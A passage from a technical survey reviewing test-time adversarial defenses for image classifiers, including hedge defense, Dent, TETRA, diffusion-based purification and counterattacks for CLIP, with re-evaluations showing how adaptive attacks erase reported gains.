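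Wu and colleagues tested their attack on RST, a network by Carmon and colleagues (2019) that uses additional unlabeled images in training.

| PGD attack computed on | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| The static model f | 63.17% | 66.38% |
| The defended classifier g | 67.08% | 65.78% |

Hedge defense's accuracy was only 0.6 points lower, at 65.78%, when the attacker knew about the defense. Wu and colleagues compare this with 63.17% for f alone and conclude that hedge defense still adds 2.61 points. But the attack uses only the cross-entropy loss, and it computes each gradient from a single random start instead of averaging over several (EoT).

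They also checked hedge defense for two signs of obfuscated gradients: a one-step attack that works better than a many-step attack, and a query attack that works better than a gradient attack. They found neither. On the TRADES network, for example, defended accuracy was 68.21% under one-step FGSM and 58.99% under PGD. But the PGD, Square and RayS figures in these comparisons come from attacks on f, and hedge defense cannot obscure the gradients of f. The checks needed attacks on g to reveal a problem.

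Defense designers often test their own work with attacks that are too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had all tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

### The re-test by Croce and colleagues

Croce and colleagues also used BPDA, but they made the attack stronger in several ways.

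- They replaced PGD on cross-entropy with APGD on the targeted DLR loss. The attack ran five times for 50 iterations, each time toward a different wrong class.
- At every iteration they averaged the gradients from four random starts of the defense, using EoT.
- They attacked a version of the defense with 5 steps instead of 20, since BPDA can be weak against long procedures, and then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step version.
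- They also transferred attacks from the static model, and counted an image as correct only if it survived both attacks.

The shorter defense also takes much less computation to attack. Each gradient requires a forward and backward pass for every step of the defense and one more for the attack. With 250 iterations and four random starts, the attack needs about 6,000 pairs of passes per image. Attacking the 20-step defense would require 21,000, and attacking f would require only 250.

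| Network | f under APGD | g, attack transferred from f | g, attack on the 5-step defense | g, worst case of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| RST | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Hedge defense appears to add between 3 and 9 points of accuracy against the transferred attack. Under the adaptive attack, it adds nothing on two networks and lowers accuracy by 2 points on the third, and it makes inference take 46 times as long. The defended RST classifier had 65.78% accuracy under the attack by Wu and colleagues and 59.6% under the adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues don't report how much each of their changes contributed.

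The evaluation used only 1,000 test images, so the loss of 2 points on the Gowal network is 20 images. Repeated runs of the defense changed the worst-case figures by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, but that doesn't account for the effect of choosing different images. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that hedge defense harms a network. There is stronger evidence that it doesn't help much, because the result was the same for all three networks.

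Wu and colleagues had not released official code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of hedge defense. An error in this version could have made the defense look worse than it is, so they checked it by reproducing one of the original results. In doing so, they found a probable reason why the defense had looked so good under AutoAttack.

### How AutoAttack hides a defense's errors

By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image if it fails to fool f or if f already mislabels that image. This can inflate the results when evaluators pass its output to g. Suppose f classifies 85 of 100 clean images correctly, and AutoAttack fools it on 29 of those 85. AutoAttack then returns 29 attacked images and 71 clean ones. If hedge defense restores the correct label on 9 of the attacked images and loses it on 1 of the 56 clean images for which the attack on f failed, measured accuracy rises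 from 56% to 64%.

For those 56 images, the attack found changes that brought them close to the boundary but discarded those changes. Hedge defense moves every image and may push one that is near the boundary to the wrong side, so the default settings leave out most of the errors that the defense causes while counting the ones it corrects. If the evaluators had run hedge defense on these failed attempts and it had misclassified 9 of them, accuracy would have stayed at 56%.

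When Croce and colleagues transferred the default output, hedge defense had 69.2% accuracy, close to the original result. When they transferred the highest-loss images, whether or not these had fooled f, accuracy fell to 65.9%. In their appendix, they attribute the 69.2% to the larger Gowal network, but their other figures match the smaller one, for which Wu and colleagues had reported 70.07% under AutoAttack.

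The same mistake also inflated SODEF's results on a smaller TRADES network, which had an accuracy of 53.9% without the defense. SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 60.9% against transferred AutoAttack images, but accuracy was only 52.2% against transferred APGD images with the highest loss.

In the original results, PGD was often more effective than AutoAttack against hedge defense, although AutoAttack is far stronger against static models. The clean images in AutoAttack's output also explain this, because PGD, as Wu and colleagues ran it, always returns its final image, even if that image doesn't fool f.

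### A second re-test on the full test set

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tested hedge defense on three networks with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The paper proposes a competing defense that switches off some of the network's neurons, so its authors had a reason to make hedge defense look weak. They used nine attacks, three computed on the defended classifier and six transferred from the static model. Hedge defense changed worst-case accuracy by −0.33, +0.10 and −0.40 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.34, 1.18 and 0.58 points.

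Wu and colleagues had apparently tested one of the three networks, since the training method (AWP, without extra images) and the clean accuracy (85.36%) both match. The two evaluations are therefore directly comparable.

| Test on the AWP network | Accuracy of f | Accuracy with hedge defense |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on f, transferred (Wu and colleagues) | 56.53% | 63.87% |
| AutoAttack on f, transferred (2024 re-test) | 56.17% | 63.71% |
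| APGD on cross-entropy, transferred (2024 re-test) | 58.83% | 61.70% |
| APGD on targeted DLR, transferred (2024 re-test) | 56.25% | 55.79% |
| Worst case of nine attacks (Wu and colleagues) | 56.51% | 59.15% |
| Worst case of nine attacks (2024 re-test) | 56.12% | 55.72% |

The two groups report almost the same results on transferred AutoAttack images. The last two rows differ mainly because the re-test includes a targeted attack that returns its highest-loss images. That attack alone removes the whole gain, and the attacker doesn't need to know that hedge defense exists. Hedge defense still corrects some images from the cross-entropy attack, raising accuracy by about 3 points, much as it did under PGD in the original tests. The paper doesn't explain why this advantage disappears with the targeted loss.

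Transferring a targeted attack doesn't always work this well. Hedge defense kept an advantage of 3 to 9 points against Croce and colleagues' transferred attack, and lost it only when they attacked the defense itself. They used different networks and fewer iterations, so the two results don't conflict, but an evaluator can't rely on either kind of attack alone.

Random noise fared no better in the re-test. Adding it to the images changed the AWP network's worst-case accuracy from 56.12% to 56.14%.

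Attacks computed on the defended classifier performed poorly. AutoAttack left the AWP network with 68.61% accuracy, almost 13 points more than the transferred targeted attack did. Under RayS, which uses only predicted labels, accuracy was 78.84% with hedge defense and 61.68% without it. With the anti-adversary layer, it was 61.75%, about the same as with no defense. Hedge defense probably disrupts RayS's search for the boundary because it moves each image from a random start, so the same image can receive different labels in different queries. The competing defense also uses random noise, and on the same network its accuracy was about 84% or 85% under RayS but below 58% in the worst case. Hedge defense may therefore slow down an attacker who can only query the service, at least until the attacker adapts to the randomness. It doesn't protect against one who can attack the static model.

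### A checklist for defenses that optimize at test time

Croce and colleagues based their recommendations for future evaluations on their experience with nine defenses. The list below follows theirs and adds recommendations from the other papers in this section.

1. Compute attacks on the static model, and transfer the highest-loss image for every input, including those where the attack failed. Other public networks can also serve as sources of attacks.
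2. Run a score-based attack such as Square and a decision-based attack such as RayS on both f and g. If g improves only when the attacker sees scores, as with the anti-adversary layer, the defense is probably just distorting the scores.
3. Attack the whole defended classifier with APGD, using several losses and restarts. *TARO* adds a technical warning about PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks. By default, PyTorch treats the defense's own gradients as constants, which silently drops the second-order term. Averaging over random starts doesn't fix this.
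4. Where useful derivatives don't exist, use BPDA and try more than one approximation. Averaging the gradients over the intermediate images can work much better than the identity, and helped reduce one defense's accuracy to 3.7%, from a reported 51.02%.
5. If the defense is random, average the gradients over several runs or fix the random seed at each attack step. The attack also shouldn't stop at its first success. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found AutoAttack much weaker than its own attack on randomized defenses, partly because AutoAttack stops once the model makes a single mistake. The next random draw may give the correct label again, so the attacker should look for an image with a high average loss.
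6. Compare the adaptive attack with attacks that ignore the defense. If the adaptive attack is weaker, it needs more work. By this test, the designers' first adaptive attack on hedge defense, which left an accuracy above 80%, should have counted as a failed attack.
7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack, and compare the result with the static model's own worst case. Report the cost of inference as well, because a defender who can afford 46 times the computation could instead spend it on a larger static model.

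## Moving inputs toward regions where clean data lies

The anti-adversary layer and hedge defense both use the logits of f to choose which direction to move the input. On an attacked image, those logits are already highest for the wrong class, and an image classified with high confidence may not resemble clean data. Other defenses therefore choose the direction using other information, such as the distance to each class, a test that clean images should pass, or a learned model of what clean images look like.

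### Entropy minimization

Dent, which Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, proposed, is still close to the confidence-based methods. At test time it lowers the Shannon entropy of the prediction,

H(p) = −Σ p_c · log p_c, with the sum over all classes c

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Dent needs no pseudo-label, but it still favors the predicted class. Following the gradient to lower the entropy H pushes each logit z_k with a weight of p_k · (log p_k + H). For probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the weights are +0.10, +0.04 and −0.13. Hedge defense's weights for the same prediction have the same signs, and both methods push the leading class up the most.

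Unlike the other methods, Dent can change the model as well as the input. It adjusts the scale and shift parameters in the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, and it blurs the image with a filter whose width it also learns. Dent then restores the parameters to their original values after each batch. Because f changes, Dent can correct an error without moving the image across one of f's original boundaries.

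The learned blur helped on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. With a small attack budget of 1.5/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 8.8% to 45.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.5%. A fixed blur without any other adaptation reached only 25.8% under attack and lowered clean accuracy to 86.2%. The learned blur lowered clean accuracy less because it nearly vanished on clean images.

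Dent's main result is a gain of more than 20 points on adversarially trained networks. A version that adapts to each image separately in six steps raised the RST network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. None of this gain came from moving the input, because Wang and colleagues left out the blur, which they found unnecessary on robust networks.

Wang and colleagues argue that Dent has an advantage because it adapts after the attacker has committed to an image. But an attacker who knows the procedure can run it in advance and see how the model will adapt. They also tested Dent on AutoAttack images made against the static model, and it still improved a robust network's accuracy from 42.0% to 50.0%. As with hedge defense, AutoAttack's default output makes this a weak test.

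In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the transfer test with PGD, using a loss that drives the network to high confidence in the wrong class. They tested seven robust networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three below are named after the groups that trained them.

| Network | Static model under AutoAttack | Dent, AutoAttack run on Dent | Dent, AutoAttack transferred | Dent, PGD transferred |
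|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (RST) | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Hendrycks | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% |

The PGD attack, which does not account for Dent, removes almost all of the gain. Chen, Wu and colleagues also built attacks that repeatedly let the defense adapt and then attack the adapted model, but these did little better than PGD. Across the seven networks, Dent's lowest accuracy under any attack ranged from 0.6 points below the static model's to 2.4 points above it. The same researchers report that an attacker who can also choose the order in which images arrive breaks Dent completely.

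### Measuring the distance to every class

Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, don't use f's prediction for the incoming image at all. Their method, TETRA, moves the image toward each class in turn and returns the class that needed the smallest change. For each class k, it starts from a change δ of zero and takes 30 gradient steps to lower

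CE(x + δ, k) + (γ/2) · ‖δ‖₂²

The cross-entropy term makes f more confident in class k, and the other term keeps the image close to the original. TETRA then compares the L2 norms of the changes.

This relies on a property of adversarially trained networks called perceptually aligned gradients. Following such a network's gradient toward a class adds features to the image that a person would associate with that class. For example, when TETRA moved a photograph of a lorikeet toward the class "toucan", it made part of the wing look slightly like a toucan. An attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat even if the network labels it a horse, so Blau and colleagues expect that turning it back into a convincing cat takes a smaller change than turning it into a convincing horse.

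There is also a connection to hedge defense that follows from the objective. At an exact minimum the gradients of the two terms cancel, so

‖δ_k‖ = ‖∇CE(x + δ_k, k)‖ / γ

The class with the shortest change is the one whose loss is flattest where the movement ends. TETRA therefore relies on a premise similar to Wu and colleagues', that the true class has the flatter loss, although TETRA's 30 fixed-length steps only approximate the minimum.

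If the classes don't differ in this way, TETRA can't correct anything. For example, the one-dimensional classifier from the discussion of the anti-adversary layer has confidence 1 / (1 + exp(−10x)) in class A. If γ is 100 and an attacker has moved an input of class A to −0.04, the best change toward A has length 0.048 and the best change toward B 0.033, so TETRA returns the wrong label B, just as f does. Because this confidence curve is symmetric, TETRA and f agree on every input.

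They often disagree on real robust networks. The table shows results for the large network by Gowal and colleagues (2020), trained against L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack | f alone | With TETRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.09% | 88.18% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 65.88% | 72.02% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 25.95% | 40.30% |
| L2, 1.0 | 27.21% | 49.21% |

The gains are largest against attacks that weren't used in training. TETRA's accuracy under attack was about 1% on an ordinary network, which supports the claim that the method needs meaningful gradients.

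But all of these attacks were made by running AutoAttack on f, then transferred to TETRA. Hedge defense gained about as much on the same network in the same kind of test, and its gains on other networks disappeared under stronger attacks. An adaptive attacker would try to shorten the path to a wrong class and lengthen the path to the right one, but Blau and colleagues don't test this. Their only attack tailored to the defense targets a faster version that considers just the classes f ranks highest. The attack tries to push the true class out of that group, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.5 points.

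Searching every class also made inference on CIFAR-10 take 23 to 127 times as long as with f alone, depending on the network.

### Self-supervised objectives and a detector of attacks

A defender can compute a self-supervised objective without knowing the image's label. Shi et al. (2020) and Mao et al. (2021) move the image to improve its score on such an objective. AID-purifier (Hwang et al., 2021) instead moves the image until a second network no longer classifies it as attacked. Croce et al. tested all three defenses, along with one by Yoon et al. (2021) that uses a learned model of clean images.

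| Defense | Reported accuracy | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Static model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Two defenses improved on the static model, and both started from a network with no robustness. Only Yoon and colleagues' gain is substantial, and it still leaves the classifier far behind the RST network, which needs a single forward pass. The other two lowered the accuracy of a network that was already robust.

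Shi and colleagues' best variant on CIFAR-10 makes two altered copies of the image and measures how much f's outputs for them differ. The network learns during training to make these outputs consistent, so inconsistency should be a sign of an attack. The defender takes five PGD steps to reduce the difference, repeats this for eleven values of ε_d, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. This takes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. However, both copies can get the same wrong label, and an attacker can look for an image that causes this.

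The reported 51.02% came from a transferred FGSM attack. In the original tests, FGSM was often stronger than PGD, a sign of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of APGD and averaged the gradients over the defense's intermediate images, which pushes all of those images toward misclassification.

Mao and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which is low when a network's internal representations of two altered copies of one image are similar and differ from those of other images. The defender lowers this loss with 40 PGD steps. In the released code, the other images come from the same batch, so in a test they have been attacked too.

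Their reported accuracy again comes from attacks on f, here the RST network. Croce and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy, 63.9%, when they transferred their own APGD images. Accuracy fell to 58.4% when they attacked the defense itself with BPDA and 16 averaged gradients, and to 56.4% when they fixed the random seed. The one-point loss compared with the static model is weak evidence of harm, because they had to reduce the batch size from 512 to 50, which may have weakened the defense. The apparent gain also seems to depend on the batch. When they kept the comparison images separate and hid them from the attacker, the defense no longer improved on the static model, even against transferred attacks.

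AID-purifier has the most direct objective. It trains a discriminator to tell attacked images from clean ones using f's internal activations. At test time, it takes ten PGD steps to lower the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image has been attacked. The discriminator adds information that f's logits lack, but it is another network that an attacker can fool.

| Dataset | Static model | AID-purifier, transferred attack | AID-purifier, direct attack |
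|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the defense appears to help against a transferred attack but lowers accuracy by about 5 points under a direct one. The defense's original evaluation included an adaptive attack that combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output, but this attack was no stronger than the transferred attacks used there.

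SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, is an apparent exception, but the static model used there is unusually weak. A longer attack reduced the defended accuracy to 25.0%, still well above the static model's. However, Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can give more than 40% robust accuracy on SVHN.

### The score and one update step

The remaining methods learn the distribution of clean images. If p(x) is the probability density of images, the score is the gradient of its logarithm,

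s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The score points in the direction in which the image becomes more typical most quickly. It does not depend on f or on any labels. To use it, the defender repeatedly takes small steps of size α:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · s(x(t))

Nobody can write down the density of real photographs, so researchers estimate the score by training a network to remove noise. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, give the reason this works. Suppose y is a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Tweedie's formula states that the average clean image that could have produced y is

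D(y) = y + σ² · s(y)

where s is now the score of the noisy images. A network that predicts D(y) therefore also provides the score, (D(y) − y) / σ². If σ is small, the density of noisy images is a slightly blurred version of the density of clean ones.

In a simplified example, each input is a single number instead of an image. Clean inputs are 0.25 for class A and 0.75 for class B, the two classes are equally common, and σ = 0.1. The classifier's boundary is misplaced at 0.40, so it labels everything above 0.40 as B. An attacker moves a class A input from 0.25 to 0.45, and the classifier mislabels it as B.

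For an input of 0.45, the clean value was 0.25 with probability 0.924 and 0.75 with probability 0.076. The average clean value is therefore 0.288, so the score is (0.288 − 0.45) / 0.01, or about −16. One step with α = 0.005 moves the input to 0.369, back across the boundary, and f labels it correctly.

The step moves the defended classifier's boundary from 0.40 to about 0.47. An attacker who starts from class A now needs a change of 0.22 instead of 0.15, while one who starts from class B needs only 0.28 instead of 0.35. If the attacker pushes the input to 0.52, the score becomes positive and the step moves the input deeper into class B. Following the score can correct a badly placed boundary, but it moves the input toward the nearest group of clean inputs, whichever class they belong to.

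### Adding noise and following the score

Yoon and colleagues use this update to defend an ordinary image classifier. They first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, about eight times the usual attack budget, to drown out the attacker's perturbation. They then take ten steps along the score, with a step size that adapts to the image. They run this process ten times with different noise and average the resulting softmax probabilities.

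The original evaluation attacked the defense with BPDA, replacing the whole purification with the identity when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues point out that this approximation is unnecessary, because the defense consists only of forward passes through the score network and the classifier, and an attacker can compute gradients through both. Their attack used ten steps of APGD, averaging 200 gradients at each step to cope with the noise. It reduced accuracy under attack from 69.71% to 33.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 86.9%.

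Diffusion models, the image generators that start from noise and remove it gradually, soon replaced these simpler score networks. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which runs part of that process on the incoming image. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a smaller a means more noise. It then runs the diffusion model in reverse. With β as the noise rate at that point and h as the step length, each step is

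x ← x + (βh/2) · x + βh · s(x) + √(βh) · fresh noise

The middle term is the score update. The other terms undo the shrinking from the mixing stage and keep the process random. The defender must add enough noise to hide the attack, but not so much that the object in the picture changes.

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 5.44 points higher than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. *Towards Better Adversarial Purification via Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training* (2024) later called AutoAttack's results on diffusion purification questionable and recommended PGD with exact gradients and EoT.

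### Diffusion purification with corrected gradients

Exact gradients are difficult to get because storing every intermediate result of a long diffusion process takes too much memory. Attackers can save memory by recomputing these results during the backward pass. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) found mistakes in every earlier implementation of this method that it examined. For instance, rounding in a popular software library could cause the backward pass to call the score network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Earlier attacks also averaged too few gradients.

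Another problem with the evaluations was that most researchers purified each attacked image once and recorded whether the label was right, even though DiffPure's output is random. Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and then measured DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images in several ways.

| How the evaluation counts an image as correct | Accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|
| One purification, best earlier attack | 62.11% |
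| One purification, corrected gradients | 48.05% |
| Majority of ten purifications, corrected gradients | 39.45% |
| All ten purifications, corrected gradients | 17.19% |

The last row suits cases where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with a spam filter, but it is too strict if the attacker gets only one try. Majority voting makes the defense less dependent on chance but requires ten times the computation. The attack behind the last two rows ran longer than the one in the second row, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the counting rule. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and eight purifications, majority voting gave about 30% to 33%.

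DiffPure therefore seems to add robustness to an ordinary classifier, which by itself gets nearly every attacked image wrong. But it no longer has an advantage over adversarial training, since the RST network keeps almost 60% accuracy under AutoAttack in a single pass.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why purified images need not be clean. The score comes from a neural network with errors of its own, and an attacker who follows the full gradient can exploit them. This answers the argument, made by supporters of diffusion purification, that its output should follow the distribution of clean images and an adversarial perturbation is therefore unlikely to survive. The conclusion holds even though they describe the attacker as optimizing the score network's parameters, which in fact stay fixed. The attacker only chooses an input image for which the network's outputs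 lead purification to an adversarial result.

Broken gradients also made MimicDiffusion, a newer method, look far more robust than it was. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to compute how changing the image affects the output. The original evaluation left these out, as CLIPure's did, and the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the second derivatives restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and only 2.73% of images were classified correctly in all 128.

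In another experiment, Kassis and colleagues dropped the usual budget and limited only a perceptual measure of how different the image looks. Their attack changes neighboring pixels together, so random noise is less able to hide the change. It reduced accuracy under majority voting to at most 3.13% for both DiffPure and a related method. These figures suggest the protection depends heavily on the type of perturbation, though they aren't comparable with results at 8/255.

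*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) combines diffusion with the idea behind the anti-adversary layer. At each reverse diffusion step, it also moves the image in the direction opposite to an attack, so the movement again depends on class information as well as on how typical the image is.

### Purification without randomness

If much of a defense's measured robustness comes from random noise, an attacker who knows the noise should do much better. Hoang and colleagues cite tests in which randomized purification lost most of its accuracy against such an attacker. Their own method, PurSAMERE, uses the same noise samples every time, so an attacker can know everything about it and does not need expectation over transformation (EoT).

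It also replaces the simple score update used by Yoon and colleagues. Hoang and colleagues object that this update only moves inputs toward points where the score is zero. In the one-dimensional example, the score is zero at 0.5, halfway between the two classes, where the density is lower than at either peak. Training errors can also make a learned score zero in the wrong place.

PurSAMERE instead looks for an image that changes little when one adds noise and then removes it:

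R(x) = (1/σ²) · average of ‖x − D(x + σξ)‖², over Gaussian noise ξ

In the same example, R is about 4.4 at the midpoint and about 0.1 at either clean value, so minimizing R leads away from the midpoint. The defense searches for a low R within a fixed L2 distance of the incoming image. It favors points where R stays low after a further small shift, because a narrow dip in R is more likely to come from an error in the score network. Hoang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches a local peak of the data density as the noise shrinks.

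They report significant gains over earlier purification methods under strong white-box attacks that know the noise samples, a harder test than most purification methods have faced. Even with the randomness removed, an attacker still needs the purifier's second-order gradients, which remain an obstacle. The theory doesn't guarantee the correct label, because the nearest peak may belong to another class, as it does for the input at 0.52.

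### Adding a model of the attack

A score describes clean images but not how an attacker changes them. *NAPPure* (2025) makes this criticism of standard purification, which relies on the general denoising ability of diffusion models. An earlier paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* by Zhang, Luo and Zhang, replaced the step-by-step reverse process with direct optimization of the image under a diffusion model. *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense* by Wesego and Rooshenas (2025) adds a term for the attack to this kind of objective.

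The idea follows from Bayes' rule. If x′ is the incoming image and x a candidate for the clean one, then

log p(x | x′) = log p(x) + log p(x′ | x) + constant

The first term on the right measures how typical the candidate is, and a pretrained diffusion model supplies its gradient. The second measures how plausible it is that an attacker turned x into x′. The defender follows the combined gradient, so a candidate has to be typical of clean images, and an attack has to be a plausible cause of its difference from the incoming image.

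The extra term can change the answer. In the one-dimensional example, suppose class B is five times as common as class A, and the attacker can change an input by at most 0.25. The defender receives 0.48. The score alone points toward class B, because B is more common. But the attacker would have had to change a clean class B input by 0.27, which is over the limit, so the input must have come from class A.

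Wesego and Rooshenas report strong robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against several common attacks. However, the added information is only as reliable as the assumptions about the attacker. Someone who knows the defense can choose a perturbation that stays within the budget but to which the model of the attack assigns low probability. A convincing test would include such perturbations and compute gradients through the whole optimization, since robust accuracy for DiffPure and MimicDiffusion fell sharply when an attack computed gradients through the whole defense.

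## Counterattacks for CLIP in embedding space

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, and its standard version was not adversarially trained. Hedge defense depends on adversarial training, and the anti-adversary layer depends on the predicted label, which is wrong after a successful attack. Several newer defenses for CLIP therefore decide how to move the image using its embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP computes for an image before comparing it with any label.

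### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The image encoder E turns an image into an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training brought the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together.

To classify an image, the user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding E(x) and each caption's embedding t_k:

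s_k = E(x) · t_k / (‖E(x)‖ · ‖t_k‖)

CLIP picks the class with the highest similarity as the label. To get probabilities, it divides the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, and applies softmax. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 become probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%.

Because the classes are captions, the user can change them without retraining, which is called zero-shot classification. If every caption embedding has length 1, the boundary between classes i and k is the set of images for which E(x) · (t_i − t_k) = 0. In embedding space, this boundary is a flat surface through the origin. The attacker exploits the image encoder, which can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the embedding.

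### What retraining costs

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) compared several ways of making CLIP robust on 16 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to satellite images. A 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 61.51% to 2.70%.

One remedy, TeCoA, continues CLIP's training on attacked images from a single dataset, here TinyImageNet. It raised average robust accuracy on the 16 other datasets to 26.54% but lowered clean accuracy to 40.25%. On photographs of food, clean accuracy fell from 83.88% to 29.98%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, so the encoder had adapted to one dataset and lost much of its general ability. FARE, which doesn't use labels, kept 51.02% clean accuracy but reached only 20.00% robust accuracy.

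Much larger training runs give better results. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 49.86% on eight datasets for DeltaCLIP-L, compared with 25.86% for FARE. DeltaCLIP-L was adversarially trained on the billion-image dataset DataComp-1B. But few CLIP users could repeat training on that scale, since each batch requires a new attack.

### Test-time counterattacks

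The defense that Xing and colleagues propose, Test-time Counterattacks (TTC), leaves CLIP's weights alone. It changes the image so that the embedding ends up as far as possible from where it started:

maximize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

The procedure has four steps.

1. Add uniform random noise δ_0 of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length: τ = ‖E(x + δ_0) − E(x)‖ / ‖E(x)‖.
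2. If τ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take N steps of PGD that increase the distance from E(x).
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, including the initial noise, with weights proportional to exp(2j) for step j. Add the average to the image and classify the result.

With N = 2, the weights are 1.6% for the initial noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second. The noise also moves the optimization's starting point away from the original image, where the distance is zero and has no useful gradient.

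TTC uses neither captions nor logits, so the way it moves an image doesn't depend on the list of classes, and nothing in its objective favors the correct class. Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle, with the caption for "cat" at 0° and the caption for "dog" at 60°, so that the boundary is at 30°. An attacker has moved a picture of a cat from 20° to 50°. A counterattack that moves the embedding by 30° could return it to 20°, which corrects the label, or take it to 80°, which leaves the label wrong.

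When an attack has a budget of 1/255 or 4/255, the clean image is within the defender's limit of 4/255. The attack has usually moved the embedding a long way, so the defender can move it far from the attacked embedding by undoing the attack. The defender may instead find another perturbation that also moves the embedding far, and which one it finds depends on the encoder.

On clean images, TTC acts as an attack. Malik and colleagues ran it with and without its threshold τ on a large CLIP model with 76.1% clean accuracy. Without the threshold, clean accuracy fell to 21.3% and robust accuracy was 70.9%, while with it, clean accuracy was 61.7% and robust accuracy was 69.7%. TTC's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well τ separates clean images from attacked ones.

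### False stability

The threshold relies on an effect that Xing and colleagues call false stability. They added noise of 1/255 and 4/255 to clean images and to images attacked with PGD, using 100 random images from each dataset. The embeddings of the attacked images moved less. A low τ is therefore a sign of an attack, so TTC counterattacks only when τ is low.

Their explanation uses a first-order approximation. For small noise n,

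E(x + n) − E(x) ≈ J(x) · n

where the Jacobian J(x) contains the derivative of every number in the embedding with respect to every pixel value. PGD repeatedly moves the image along the gradient of the loss, which is the product of the loss's gradient in embedding space and J. Xing and colleagues argue that the attacked image x′ therefore lies where J responds most strongly in the direction of the attack. Random noise spreads over all directions and has only a tiny component in that one. They conclude that noise moves the embedding of a clean image more, so that ‖J(x)n‖ > ‖J(x′)n‖.

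The conclusion doesn't follow. If each pixel value receives independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the average squared movement of the embedding is

(ε²/3) · (the sum of the squares of all entries of J)

A strong response in one direction adds to this sum. Suppose an encoder stretches two independent directions by 3 each at the clean image, and by 5 and 1 at the attacked image. The sums of squares are 18 and 26, so noise moves the attacked embedding more, even though the encoder responds mostly in one direction there. The attacked embedding moves less only if the encoder is flatter overall at x′. A more likely reason for the smaller movement is that PGD raises the loss until it approaches a plateau, where small changes have little effect.

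The effect is real, since Malik and colleagues reproduced it on another CLIP model. It also isn't a side effect of dividing by the embedding's length, because Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FPT-Noise* that attacks tend to shorten the embedding, which would make τ larger.

### Noise that undoes attacks and noise that doesn't

Wu and colleagues, who designed hedge defense, had observed the opposite, that noise changes the labels of attacked images more easily than those of clean ones. Differences between the experiments explain most of the conflict.

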